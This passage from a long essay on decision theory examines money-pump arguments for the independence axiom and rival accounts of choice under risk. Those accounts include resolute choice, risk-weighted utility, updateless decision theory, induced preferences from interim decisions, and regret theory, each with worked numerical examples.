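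This kind of defence also works better for some axioms than for others. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. LaValle found continuity much more doubtful than independence whenever the outcomes have an ethical side. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that defending different versions of independence requires different assumptions.

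### What survives a weaker separability

Gul and Lantto asked how much of Hammond's result would remain if one took Machina's objection seriously. If an agent may choose differently after a risk because it is disappointed or elated, it should have no reason to do so when the risk took away nothing it wanted and added nothing new. They therefore proposed a weaker principle. Suppose a lottery is among the best available at the start, and the agent later reaches a point where it can still have that lottery and all its other options were also available at the start. Choosing that lottery must still be acceptable.

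They also considered a requirement of simplicity. Suppose a commuter has two equally good plans, and no other plan is better: drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun should be just as good, because what the commuter does on a rainy day shouldn't depend on what he or she would have done on a sunny one.

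Gul and Lantto prove that if an agent's plans always maximise one continuous ranking of final lotteries, and the agent always prefers better chances of better prizes, then the two requirements are equivalent to each other and to a property called betweenness. Under betweenness, an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Independence implies betweenness, but not vice versa.

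The common ratio effect fits comfortably into the gap. Imagine an agent that values a lottery by its average utility but gives the outcome "nothing" double weight in the average, a simple case of what economists call weighted utility. Let u(0) = 0, u(3000) = 0.72 and u(4000) = 1. The four lotteries then score as follows:

- 3000 for sure: 0.72
- 80% chance of 4000: 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67
- 25% chance of 3000: (0.25 × 0.72) / (0.25 + 2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.103
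- 20% chance of 4000: 0.2 / (0.2 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.111

This agent takes the sure 3000 in the first problem and the chance of 4000 in the second. It also satisfies betweenness, because the score of a mixture always lies between the scores of the lotteries in it.

Gul and Lantto conclude that anyone who wants a theory of risk that extends sensibly to decisions over time should consider only preferences with this property. That excludes many rivals of expected utility, including any in which an agent indifferent between two lotteries would pay to avoid tossing a coin between them. It doesn't exclude the agent in the money pump, if that agent gives up full separability. When the ticket wins at noon, the agent chooses between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000. Neither of those lotteries was available in the morning, so the weaker principle doesn't apply, and the agent can keep the gamble as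 planned.

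## The case that preferences can be coherent without independence

An agent that gives up separability can avoid exploitation by the trader by keeping the gamble at noon, but it still needs a reason to do so. Once the ticket has won, the 75% chance of losing has passed, and letting it affect the next choice looks like the mistake of a gambler who thinks past roulette spins affect the next one. Those who defend preferences without independence therefore look for cases where a past risk clearly should affect a later choice.

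### The mother's coin

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) gives the best-known example. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Her preference for the toss violates independence, because she finds both possible results exactly as good as giving the treat to Abigail, and the axiom then requires her to find the toss exactly as good too.

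The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and he asks for another toss. If only what can still happen matters, he has a point, and the same argument will apply after every toss he loses. His mother answers that he had his chance.

Machina thinks she is right, and that the same goes for risk in general. A risk that someone has run without its coming about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still be relevant. Past consumption often affects what people want next. Someone who had fish for lunch, for example, may want something else for dinner.

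Suppose an agent ranks whole lotteries by some function V, which need not be an average of utilities. It arrives at a choice between A and B that it had a probability p of reaching, and it would have received C otherwise. Machina's agent does not compare V(A) with V(B). It compares

V(A with probability p, C otherwise) with V(B with probability p, C otherwise).

The whole tree offered these lotteries at the start, so the agent ranks them as it did then, and the holder of the winning ticket keeps the gamble. If a losing ticket had also paid 3000, the same agent might well take the 3000 at noon, since taking it would make 3000 certain in the tree as a whole. Machina therefore answers Raiffa's first question with yes, the choice at 9:05 may depend on what Q was.

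It is less clear that the mother's reasons carry over to money. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that she refuses a second toss because it would make the children's chances unequal. If she tossed once more whenever Abigail won, Benjamin would have a three-quarters chance and Abigail a quarter. On their view, a fair chance benefits even the child who loses, and the mother would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result. They also think she has good reason to avoid some information. She has to decide which child gets heads before she sees how the coin landed, because otherwise the toss gives neither child a chance. This is a reasonable answer to Wakker's complaint about people who refuse free information, at least where the refusal serves a purpose like hers.

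Bradley and Stefánsson find no such lasting benefit in Allais's problems. After coming through the first draw, someone who dislikes risk or fears regret can still remove all the remaining risk by taking the sure prize. They conclude that this person should plan from the start to take the sure prize, and then take it, even if the person would choose the gamble in the one-stage version. This plan satisfies separability but violates reduction. A ticket holder who reasons this way refuses the morning trade and doesn't want to cancel the right to exchange the gamble for 3000, so the trader earns nothing.

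The mother's preferences satisfy independence if we describe her outcomes more finely, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". This description seems natural for the mother, because fairness is part of how she treats her children. It seems much less natural for someone alone with a lottery ticket, so the mother's example gives only limited support to the ticket holder who keeps the gamble.

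### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different way of giving up separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute agent considers the whole decision tree, picks the plan it likes best, and then takes each step because it is part of that plan. The agent need not share Machina's view of past risks, and it may admit at noon that it would take the 3000 if it were facing the choice for the first time.

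In the first set of trades, the agent's preferred plan is to trade once and then hold, which gives a 20% chance of 3990 and otherwise a loss of 10. So it pays the morning fee and, if the ticket wins, turns down the second offer. It has paid 10 for a lottery it prefers to the one it had, and no sequence of choices would have given it the same lottery for less.

The resolute agent also avoids the other two problems. It does not pay to cancel a free right or to avoid seeing the result of the draw.

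| | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paid trades | Pays twice and is worse off in every event | Keeps the original ticket | Pays once and keeps the gamble |
| Gamble in hand, with a free right to exchange it for 3000 | Intends to keep the gamble, then exchanges it | Pays 10 to cancel the right | Keeps the gamble and pays nothing |
| Result of the draw in an envelope | Looks, then takes the 3000 | Would pay not to look | Looks, then keeps the gamble |

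In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson raises a dilemma for this agent, which Thornley summarises in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. If the agent still prefers the 3000 at noon, when it chooses, it acts against its own preference, which looks like a failure to pursue its ends. If it no longer prefers the 3000, the plan has changed its preferences, and needing to change them to stay out of trouble is a reason to doubt the ones it started with.

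Machina's agent can answer that it ranks whole lotteries, or whole trajectories, and that this ranking never changes. *On The Independence Axiom* gives much the same answer. At noon the agent prefers to keep the gamble, just as it did in the morning, so it neither acts against a preference nor acquires a new one. This is consistent, but it has the awkward result that two people with the same wealth, tastes and options must sometimes choose differently because only one of them has come through an earlier draw. Everyone has come through countless earlier risks. Machina therefore needs some principle for where the tree begins, because if it starts at birth, even the sure 3000 in the first common ratio problem lies at the end of one unlikely branch, and it is no longer obvious that his agent would take it.

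Johanna Thoma accepts that the agent may act against its preference but denies that this is irrational. Instrumental rationality consists in serving an agent's ends, so in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) she asks which of the agent's attitudes define those ends.

Suppose first that an agent's preferences between lotteries are ends in their own right. If a sophisticated agent takes the 3000 at noon, it serves the ends it has at noon, and critics cannot fault it for neglecting a ranking of lotteries that are no longer available. On this assumption, they can't fault an agent for much else either. An agent might want certainty so badly that it prefers a sure 10 to a gamble that pays either 11 or 12. If that desire defines its ends, choosing the sure 10 is not irrational, even though it pays less in every event.

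If only outcomes are ends, and lotteries are just means of getting them, then paying 10 to cancel a free right is a mistake, because the agent could have had more money however the draws came out. But on this view an agent also has some freedom in how much risk it takes to get what it wants. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that cares only about how many cookies it eats and must choose between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Either choice seems consistent with caring only about cookies. If so, keeping the gamble at noon is also consistent with an agent's interest in money, even if the agent prefers the 3000. It can therefore avoid the loss without changing its preferences.

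Thoma concludes that the argument from sequential trades fails however one understands an agent's ends. Her reply answers Gustafsson, but it leaves preferences between lotteries with very little authority over choice. The agent may equally well refuse to pay in the morning and then take the 3000 at noon. This also avoids the loss, but the agent then never acts on its preference for the 20% chance of 4000. Thoma accepts this, and grants that separable preferences are another good way to avoid trouble. Her argument defends people who violate independence, but it gives them no reason to continue.

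### A formula for caution

A defender of Allais's choices also has to say how the rest of a lottery should affect the choice. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that someone with a large safety net can afford more risk. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite in Allais's problems. The safety net there is the 89% chance of 1 million that both options share, and people gamble only when it is removed.

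The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a more exact theory, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Its mathematics resembles that of earlier theories meant to describe how people behave, but Buchak defends it as an account of how they may rationally behave. Besides utilities and probabilities, each agent has a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. For outcomes ordered from worst to best, x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the value of a lottery is

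u(x₁) + r(probability of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(probability of x₃ or better) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, the least it can get, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r curves upwards, so that r(p) is less than p between 0 and 1, the agent gives possible improvements less weight than their probabilities. This makes it cautious for a reason separate from how it values money.

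Take r(p) = (p + p²)/2, and let the agent value money in exact proportion to its amount. The four common ratio lotteries then come out as follows:

- 3000 for sure: 3000
- 80% chance of 4000: 0.72 × 4000 = 2880
- 25% chance of 3000: 0.15625 × 3000 ≈ 469
- 20% chance of 4000: 0.12 × 4000 = 480

So the agent makes both of the usual choices. With the same r, it also makes the usual choices in Allais's problems if 5 million is worth about 1.11 to 1.27 times as much to it as 1 million, on a scale where getting nothing is worth zero.

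Some cautious risk functions don't produce the common ratio effect. With r(p) = p², choosing the sure 3000 requires u(3000) to be more than 0.64 of u(4000), and choosing the 20% chance of 4000 over the 25% chance of 3000 requires it to be less than 0.64. These requirements contradict each other, just as they do under expected utility, where the number is 0.8. To produce the effect, r(0.8)/r(1) must be smaller than r(0.2)/r(0.25).

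Buchak separates the value of money from the attitude to risk, while expected utility theory represents both with a single utility curve. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* reports her analogy with population ethics, where someone may prefer a more equal distribution of welfare to a larger total. An agent deciding under risk is, in a sense, distributing goods among its possible future selves, and it may similarly care more about the ones who do badly.

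This kind of caution has a strange side effect. Doody, in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, shows that an agent whose risk function curves upwards will often object to settling a tie by tossing a coin. The agent above is indifferent between a sure 2880 and an 80% chance of 4000. If a coin toss decides between them, it has a 40% chance of 4000, a 50% chance of 2880 and a 10% chance of nothing. By the formula this is worth

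0.855 × 2880 + 0.28 × 1120 = 2776,

so the agent would pay about 100 to choose either option outright and leave the coin in its pocket. It violates betweenness, which Gul and Lantto thought any sensible theory of choice over time should keep. It also has the opposite attitude to Machina's mother, who would rather toss.

The formula also doesn't settle by itself what to do at noon. The 3000 scores higher when the formula is applied only to what can still happen (3000 to 2880), but the gamble scores higher when it is applied to the whole tree (480 to 469), so someone who adopts the formula still has to decide whether to be resolute.

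### What remains if separability stays

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, worked out how far a formula like Buchak's can be combined with separability. In one of their examples, a firm chooses how to make a product, learns the unit cost, and then chooses how to market it. The firm can work backwards, replacing each later choice with the guaranteed sum it finds equally good. Anyone who does this keeps both separability and dynamic consistency.

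They add a condition called sequential consistency. If the firm uses one family of formulas at each step when working backwards, its resulting ranking of complete plans should also belong to that family. Otherwise the firm accepts the axioms behind a theory at every step and breaks them overall. For trees with two stages, they found the following:

| Family of theories | Where it may depart from expected utility |
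|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility, which includes Buchak's formula | Only in the last stage |
| Theories that satisfy betweenness | Only in the first stage |
| Weighted utility | Nowhere |
| Multiple priors | In both stages |

With more stages, the first three results stay the same and multiple priors still survives throughout. In the multiple-priors theory, an agent unsure of the probabilities considers a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. The theory is little help with the common ratio problems, which state the odds, because it is the same as expected utility if the set contains only those odds.

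At noon, the Buchak-style agent takes the 3000, which it values above the gamble's 2880. The restriction requires it to use ordinary averages in the first stage, so a 25% chance of reaching the 3000 is worth 750 and a 25% chance of reaching the gamble is worth 720. It therefore plans to take the 3000. But it still prefers a one-stage 20% chance of 4000 to a one-stage 25% chance of 3000. It still shows the common ratio effect only because it treats two-stage and one-stage lotteries differently, and Bradley and Stefánsson arrive at the same position.

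The agent that gave "nothing" double weight in the previous section fares worse because it used weighted utility. It can still depart from expected utility only if it gives up either separability or the requirement to use one family of formulas throughout.

Sarin and Wakker don't consider this a conclusive argument for expected utility, because an agent need not adopt the same principles in every decision tree. It might treat the production and marketing stages as separable, but not if the events came in another order, just as a household can budget separately for food and clothing without treating every pair of goods that way. But they concede that anyone who finds sequential consistency reasonable and dislikes the restrictions can take their results as an argument for expected utility.

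### Giving up completeness instead

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that Allais's choices show no violation of independence. In his 1986 account, the chooser has not decided how much the sums are worth, so we should represent them by a set of utility functions. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of these functions. When several options are admissible, the person may choose among them on other grounds, such as which has the best worst outcome.

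In the common ratio problems, suppose the agent's utility functions put u(3000) anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85, with u(4000) = 1. In the first problem, some of these functions favour the sure 3000 and others favour the gamble, so both options are admissible. The agent then compares their worst outcomes, which are 3000 for the sure option and nothing for the gamble, and takes the 3000. In the second problem both options are again admissible, but the worst outcome of each is nothing, so the agent can choose the one with the larger prize.

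Every function in the set obeys independence, and the agent strictly prefers neither option in either problem. The choices show only how the agent picks when it has no strict preference, so an observer who infers a preference from each choice is mistaken. This explanation requires the agent's range of uncertainty to include the critical value of 0.8, so it fits people who find the choices close better than people who find them easy.

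Levi's agent does fairly well against the trader. Suppose it holds the gamble, is free to exchange it, and can pay 10 to cancel that right. It foresees that it will take the 3000 if the ticket wins. If the fee is small enough, paying and not paying are both admissible, but paying has the worse worst result, a loss of 10, so the agent doesn't pay. Levi didn't need resolute choice, and Thoma lists him among those who doubt that acting against one's preferences can be rational.

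But a money pump can also exploit incomplete preferences. An agent that ranks neither the 3000 nor the gamble above the other may exchange the 3000 for the gamble, and then the gamble for 2990. Levi's agent would refuse the first exchange because it checks the worst outcome, but its incomplete preferences alone would not rule that exchange out.

### Choosing a policy for every observation

On LessWrong, doubts about independence helped to produce a theory of choice called updateless decision theory, as its originator, Wei Dai, recounts in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. In 2009 he argued that the axiom fails when people are uncertain about where they are in the world, for instance about which of two identical copies they are. Both copies exist, so what one receives can affect what it would be good for the other to receive. Two copies who will share a flat, for example, would rather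 get a fridge and a washing machine than two fridges. The outcomes of a coin toss can't complement each other in this way, because only one of them happens. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, argued that the point extends to other kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up the theory two months later.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, which says what to do after each thing it might observe, and judges the policy from the standpoint it had before observing anything. When the ticket wins at noon, the agent does what the best policy prescribes for winning, and it still counts the case in which the ticket lost when deciding which policy is best. With the usual common ratio preferences, the agent keeps the gamble, as a resolute agent would, but it doesn't need to have made a plan that morning.

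In a 2022 comment quoted in the essay, the researcher Scott Garrabrant said that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that once people observe something, they stop caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. He thought this assumption was wrong, and that the concept of maximising expected utility was therefore a mistake.

A standard example in favour of his view is Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can read intentions will offer rescue only if the traveller will pay 100 in town. A traveller who considers only what lies ahead will not pay once safe in town. The driver foresees this and drives on. A traveller who follows the best policy will pay, so the driver stops to help.

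This is a good reason to doubt separability but not independence, because the policy of paying has the higher expected utility under an ordinary utility function. One commenter points out that, in general, an updateless agent can obey independence when it chooses between policies, even if its separate actions look odd. The essay itself discusses a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein in which a genie compares complete tables of instructions for every situation and still has to maximise expected utility. She reasons that if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, the plan should already seem more attractive before the experiment.

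Dai's first version of the theory also used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. He called this a temporary placeholder, and he says that as far as he knows the problem is still open. So updatelessness removes a premise that Hammond needs, but it gives no argument for ranking policies in a way that violates independence. In the ticket example, an expected utility maximiser with u(3000) = 0.85 takes the 3000 whether it updates or not.

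### Does growth over time break the axiom?

*On The Independence Axiom* tries to supply such an argument from ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. It starts from the difference between the average over many people and one person's outcome over time. Suppose a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who stakes everything each round will almost certainly lose nearly all of it over time. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth.

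In this setting, an agent that maximises growth over time behaves as if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. When gains and losses are fixed sums that add up, the agent should, under the theory, value money linearly. The essay argues that such an agent has no fixed utility function, because the right one depends on the process the agent faces. It also claims that the agent is naturally resolute, since it picks a strategy for the whole trajectory and keeps to it.

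Several commenters were unconvinced. One noted that keeping to a strategy doesn't show that an agent has given up separability, because expected utility maximisers also keep to their plans. To show that, the essay would need a case where the growth maximiser sticks with one action even though it would choose another if it considered the remaining options afresh.

Another commenter argued that the agent has one fixed goal and adapts its policy to the situation. Someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth will stake a quarter of their wealth on the coin above. Offered many small bets for fixed sums, the same person will be nearly risk-neutral about each one, because the logarithm is almost linear over small changes in wealth. This person satisfies independence, because they maximise expected utility, and seems to do everything praised in the essay.

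The author replied that the two agents choose differently when the sums are large. Suppose a person with 100 can toss a coin to win 60 or lose 50. The linear agent would accept the bet, but the logarithmic agent would refuse because it values equal chances of 160 and 50 at only about 89, less than the 100 it already has. The commenter answered that refusing is the better way to pursue growth, since two such losses in a row would leave the person with nothing.

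The author's last defence is that a growth maximiser ranks outcomes together with the process that produces them, so its choice between A and B can change with the process on the other branch. But independence concerns rankings of lotteries over outcomes. If the process is part of the outcome, the two choices involve different outcomes and the axiom isn't violated. Otherwise, the agent needs some reason to care about the process beyond the wealth it leads to. The author accuses defenders of independence of saving the axiom by adding detail to the description of outcomes, but the author's own counterexample also depends on how much that description includes.

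## When other decisions must be made before the lottery is resolved

The tenant who had to sign or refuse a lease before learning the result of a gamble may appear to violate independence to an observer who sees only how the tenant ranks lotteries. Economists call such a ranking an induced preference because it results from other decisions the person must make before learning the lottery's outcome.

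### A purchase that cannot wait

Suppose an agent must decide today whether to commit to buying a van, and will learn the result of a lottery next week. With the prize money, the van is a good buy. Without it, the agent can't pay and loses heavily on the deal. Its utilities are as follows:

| | Wins 3000 | Wins 4000 | Wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the purchase | 10 | 11 | −10 |
| Does not commit | 5 | 7 | 0 |

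For each lottery, the agent works out the expected utility of committing and of not committing, and does whichever is better.

| Lottery | Value if it commits | Value if it does not | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 for sure | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | −5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20% chance of 4000 | −5.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

So the agent takes the sure 3000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of 4000 in the second, which is the common ratio effect.

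Independence holds if the decision about the van is fixed in advance. An agent that had already committed to buying it would take the safer lottery in both problems, because ending up with nothing would be very bad. An agent that had ruled out buying it would take the riskier lottery in both (5.6 against 5, and 1.4 against 1.25). The choices violate independence only because the agent buys the van in one problem and not in the other.

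Now suppose the agent learns the result before deciding on the van. It buys if it has won anything and doesn't otherwise, so 3000 is worth 10, 4000 is worth 11 and nothing is worth 0. The sure 3000 beats the 80% chance of 4000 by 10 to 8.8, and the 25% chance of 3000 beats the 20% chance of 4000 by 2.5 to 2.2. The agent no longer violates independence, although its tastes, the prizes and the odds haven't changed.

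### Why waiting bends the ranking

Let u(a, x) be the utility of outcome x when the agent has taken action a. If the action is fixed, the value of a lottery is

p₁·u(a, x₁) + p₂·u(a, x₂) + …

This sum is linear in the probabilities, as in ordinary expected utility. But the agent picks the best action for each lottery, so the lottery's value, V, is the largest of these sums.

Consider a chance p of winning 3000. Without the purchase it is worth 5p, and with the purchase it is worth 20p − 10. On a graph these are two straight lines that cross at p = 2/3. Below that point the agent doesn't buy and V follows the flatter line, and above it the agent buys and V follows the steeper one. The result is a line with an upward bend, and in general the maximum of any set of linear functions is convex. For any lotteries P and Q and any probability q, this means

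V(P with probability q, Q otherwise) ≤ q·V(P) + (1 − q)·V(Q).

On the right-hand side, the agent learns whether it faces P or Q before it acts, so it can choose a suitable action for each, while on the left it has to choose one action for both. If P is the sure 3000, Q is nothing and q is a quarter, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 2.5. The difference is the value to the agent of learning early. Under expected utility with no interim decision, the two sides would always be equal.

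Economists first worked this out for consumers who must decide how much to spend before they know their future income. Mossin (1969), in *A note on uncertainty and preferences in a temporal context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, showed that such a consumer can satisfy expected utility theory when ranking patterns of consumption, but still rank gambles over income in a way that no utility function for income can represent. Chew and Ho (1994), in *Hope*, credit Spence and Zeckhauser's paper and a 1972 paper on the same problem by Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani with the observation that an expected utility maximiser who can plan always prefers to learn the result early. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) gives the practical consequence for someone analysing a decision, which is that a lottery's utility won't equal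 its expected utility if people must make consumption decisions while they wait.

David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave a general treatment in 1979, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, studied a slightly wider class of preferences. In these models the interim action is usually physical, such as saving, investing or choosing what to buy. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who may get a large promotion in a few years. If she learns now that she will get it, she can save less or borrow more. If she has to wait to find out, spending more now could leave her with debts she can't comfortably repay.

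The action can also be something no observer would notice, like thinking. Ergin and Sarver describe a student who has to rank two schools. She will get the school she ranks higher unless another student applies to one of them, in which case she will be assigned to the other. Comparing the schools takes effort, so she would like to know whether her ranking will matter before she compares them. Someone choosing between 3000 and a gamble might similarly think less hard when there is a 75% chance that the choice won't count.

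### What it permits and what it rules out

This account can explain the common ratio effect, but it doesn't predict it. Suppose the purchase is worth making only with the larger prize, so that committing gives 3 for 3000, 10 for 4000 and −2 for nothing, while not committing gives 5, 6 and 0. This agent prefers the 80% chance of 4000 to the sure 3000 (7.6 against 5), but prefers a 25% chance of 3000 to a 20% chance of 4000 (1.25 against 1.2). It switches from the riskier option to the safer one, the direction Jain and Nielsen found to be more common. An observer who knows nothing about the interim decision can't predict whether the agent will switch, or in which direction.

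An agent with induced preferences may also pay to avoid a coin toss. To the agent considering the van, a 60% chance of 4000 and a 71% chance of 3000 are both worth 4.2, but it would buy the van only if it had the second. If a coin toss determines which one it gets, and it must decide whether to buy the van before the toss, the combination is worth only about 3.9. Sarver (2018) notes that economists sometimes call this kind of preference mixture aversion. It violates betweenness, but Gul and Lantto's argument for betweenness applies to agents whose plans maximise a single ranking of final lotteries over prizes, and this agent also cares about purchases.

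Because of convexity, a mixture of two lotteries can never be better than both of them, so planning can't explain why Machina's mother prefers to toss a coin. If more money is better under every action, the agent never prefers a lottery that offers worse chances of every prize. It also has no reason to refuse free news about the lottery, because it can always ignore the news and act as it would have anyway. Wakker's agent with the sealed envelope would therefore need a different explanation.

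These limits are fairly loose. Any continuous convex function of the probabilities is the upper envelope of a family of linear functions, though the family may have to be infinite. For any ranking with this shape, a theorist can therefore invent a hidden action that would produce it. This is useful in a model, but it is a weak defence of an actual person's choices unless someone can identify what that person had to decide.

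### The trader returns

Since the agent maximises expected utility over the whole tree, no sequence of trades it foresees can make it pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning 3000 in a draw at noon. The trader again offers to swap the prize for an 80% chance of 4000, and after the draw offers to swap it back.

If the agent can wait until the afternoon to decide on the van, it can take the noon result into account. In the morning, the ticket with the 3000 prize is worth 2.5 (a quarter of 10) and the ticket with the gamble 1.7 (a quarter of 6.8), so the agent refuses the first trade. If it must decide before noon, it doesn't buy the van. It then values the 3000 ticket at 1.25 and the gamble ticket at 1.4, and will pay a small fee to switch to the gamble. If the ticket wins, it values the gamble at 5.6 and the 3000 at 5, so it refuses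 to trade back. The trader, who expected two fees, collects none in the first case and one in the second.

The agent does all this without giving up separability. At noon it considers only what can still happen, and it keeps the gamble because it can no longer buy the van. If a trader had asked it to choose between the 3000 and the gamble on another day, when it could still buy the van, the trader would have learned something true about its preferences but wrongly predicted what it would do at noon.

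The purchase can also produce the common ratio effect by making the agent choose differently in forms (b) and (c). Suppose the agent has to decide on the van immediately after it chooses between the 3000 and the gamble. In form (b), it has already survived the 75% chance of getting nothing when it chooses, so it takes the 3000 and buys. In form (c), it has to make both decisions before that risk is resolved, so it takes the gamble and doesn't buy. It has a good reason to violate timing independence, because moving the first choice also moves the decision on the van. Cubitt and colleagues found their shift between these two forms, although their experiment did not include a purchase.

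This also reveals a gap in Raiffa's argument about the urn. An agent who announces a choice at 8:55 and makes it at 9:05 has no other decisions to make in between. Chew and Epstein (1989) point out that time in arguments of this kind is "conceptual rather than real", because the money at the end is the only source of utility. People who must also decide how much to spend and save as time passes can reasonably care about when they learn the result.

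### Two trips and a laptop

The LessWrong user kilobug reached a similar conclusion in *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* (2013), using presents instead of money. Kilobug would most like a trip to Ecuador, then a laptop, then a trip to Iceland. Lottery D gives an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop, and lottery E an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. Because kilobug prefers the laptop to Iceland, independence requires preferring D to E. But E guarantees a trip, so kilobug can book time off work, start the passport paperwork and buy a backpack before knowing the result, while under D these preparations might be wasted. Kilobug might therefore prefer E, and concludes that the axiom ignores the value of information.

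Commenters replied that the outcomes were incomplete, because an outcome should be a whole history of what happens to someone, including the weeks of not knowing. One commenter listed six outcomes, each of the three presents with and without preparation. With these outcomes, the axioms imply that E with preparation is better than E without it. They also imply that E with preparation is better than D with preparation, if a prepared trip to Iceland is better than getting a laptop after preparing for a trip that never happens. They don't settle whether E with preparation is better than D without it, which depends on how large the utilities are.

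Suppose Ecuador is worth 10 with preparation and 6 without, the laptop is worth 4 with preparation and 8 without, and Iceland is worth 7 with preparation. Then E is worth 8.5 and D is worth 7, so the author's choice maximises expected utility.

The author objected that one can always save the axioms by "mangling enough the events", and that someone who does this no longer needs the axioms. But the extra detail in this case describes ordinary things that a person either does or doesn't do, and it lets us predict what will happen if the person learns which present is coming before having to prepare. D is then worth 9, the average of 10 and 8, while E is still worth 8.5, so if preparation explains the original preference, that preference should reverse.

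### Putting the feeling into the outcome

The same move is harder to check when the added detail is a feeling. Disappointment depends on how the outcome compares with what the person expected from the chosen lottery, and regret on how it compares with what the rejected option would have paid. In 1982, David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed theories in which people consider possible regret when they choose. Bell published a similar theory of disappointment in 1985.

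A simple scoring rule shows how regret can produce the common ratio effect. Suppose an agent gives 1 point to an outcome 1000 better than the rejected option's, 5 points to one 3000 better and 7 points to one 4000 better. The points rise more than proportionally with the difference, which fits the idea that missing a big opportunity is especially painful.

In the first problem, the gamble has an 80% chance of finishing 1000 ahead, worth 0.8 points. The sure 3000 has a 20% chance of finishing 3000 ahead, worth 1 point, so the agent takes it. In the second problem, suppose each lottery has its own draw. The gamble has a 15% chance of being the only one to pay, and both have a 5% chance of paying together, so the gamble gets 0.15 × 7 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.1 points. The 3000 has a 20% chance of being the only one to pay, worth 1 point, so the agent takes the gamble.

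*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gets the same choices from Bell's formula, which adds the term 1 − e^(−λr) to the money received. Here r is the amount by which the chosen option beat the other, and λ sets how strongly the agent reacts to regret. The paper reports that the formula fits the usual choices when λ is at least 0.003. Even 0.003 is a very strong reaction, since missing out on 3000 then feels as bad as losing about 8,100, and missing out on 4000 as bad as losing about 163,000. These figures result from the steep exponential curve, and the milder scoring rule above gives the same choices without such extreme reactions.

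Koch and colleagues describe each result by the decision taken and what every option would have paid. They show that an agent who cares about missed alternatives can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over results described this way. On the usual description, the lotteries in the second problem are those of the first, each mixed with the same 75% chance of nothing. On the fuller description, the results mixed in are different, because one includes choosing the gamble and the other includes choosing the 3000. Independence therefore does not restrict the pair of choices.

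Regret theory predicts no common ratio effect if a single draw decides whether both lotteries in the second problem can still pay out. The agent then never wins 4000 when the other option would have paid nothing. The gamble gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points and the 3000 gets 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the agent takes the 3000. In forms (b) and (c), both options depend on the same chance event, so regret alone gives no reason to choose differently in the two forms. This counts against regret as an explanation of the shift that Cubitt and colleagues found.

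It also has a more awkward consequence. Suppose someone draws one of three numbered balls, and three tickets pay as follows:

| | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 0 | 1000 | 4000 |
| Blue ticket | 1000 | 4000 | 0 |
| Green ticket | 4000 | 0 | 1000 |

The red ticket wins 4000 more than the blue one on ball 3, which is worth 7 points. The blue ticket wins 1000 more on ball 1 and 3000 more on ball 2, which is worth 6 points in total. So the agent prefers red to blue, and by the same arithmetic it prefers blue to green and green to red. All three tickets give the same chances of the same prizes, yet a trader who offers them two at a time could charge the agent for every exchange.

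Koch and colleagues accept that regret can violate transitivity when we define preferences over the outcomes that actually occur. Their fuller description treats choosing red over blue and choosing red over green as different things, so there is no cycle. The agent's preferences then satisfy the axioms, but the trader still collects the fees. An agent could avoid the fees by comparing each ticket with both of the others at once, which gives all three the same score. Koch and colleagues apply this kind of comparison to all four common ratio lotteries, and Bell's formula still gives the usual choices.

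### Which differences may count

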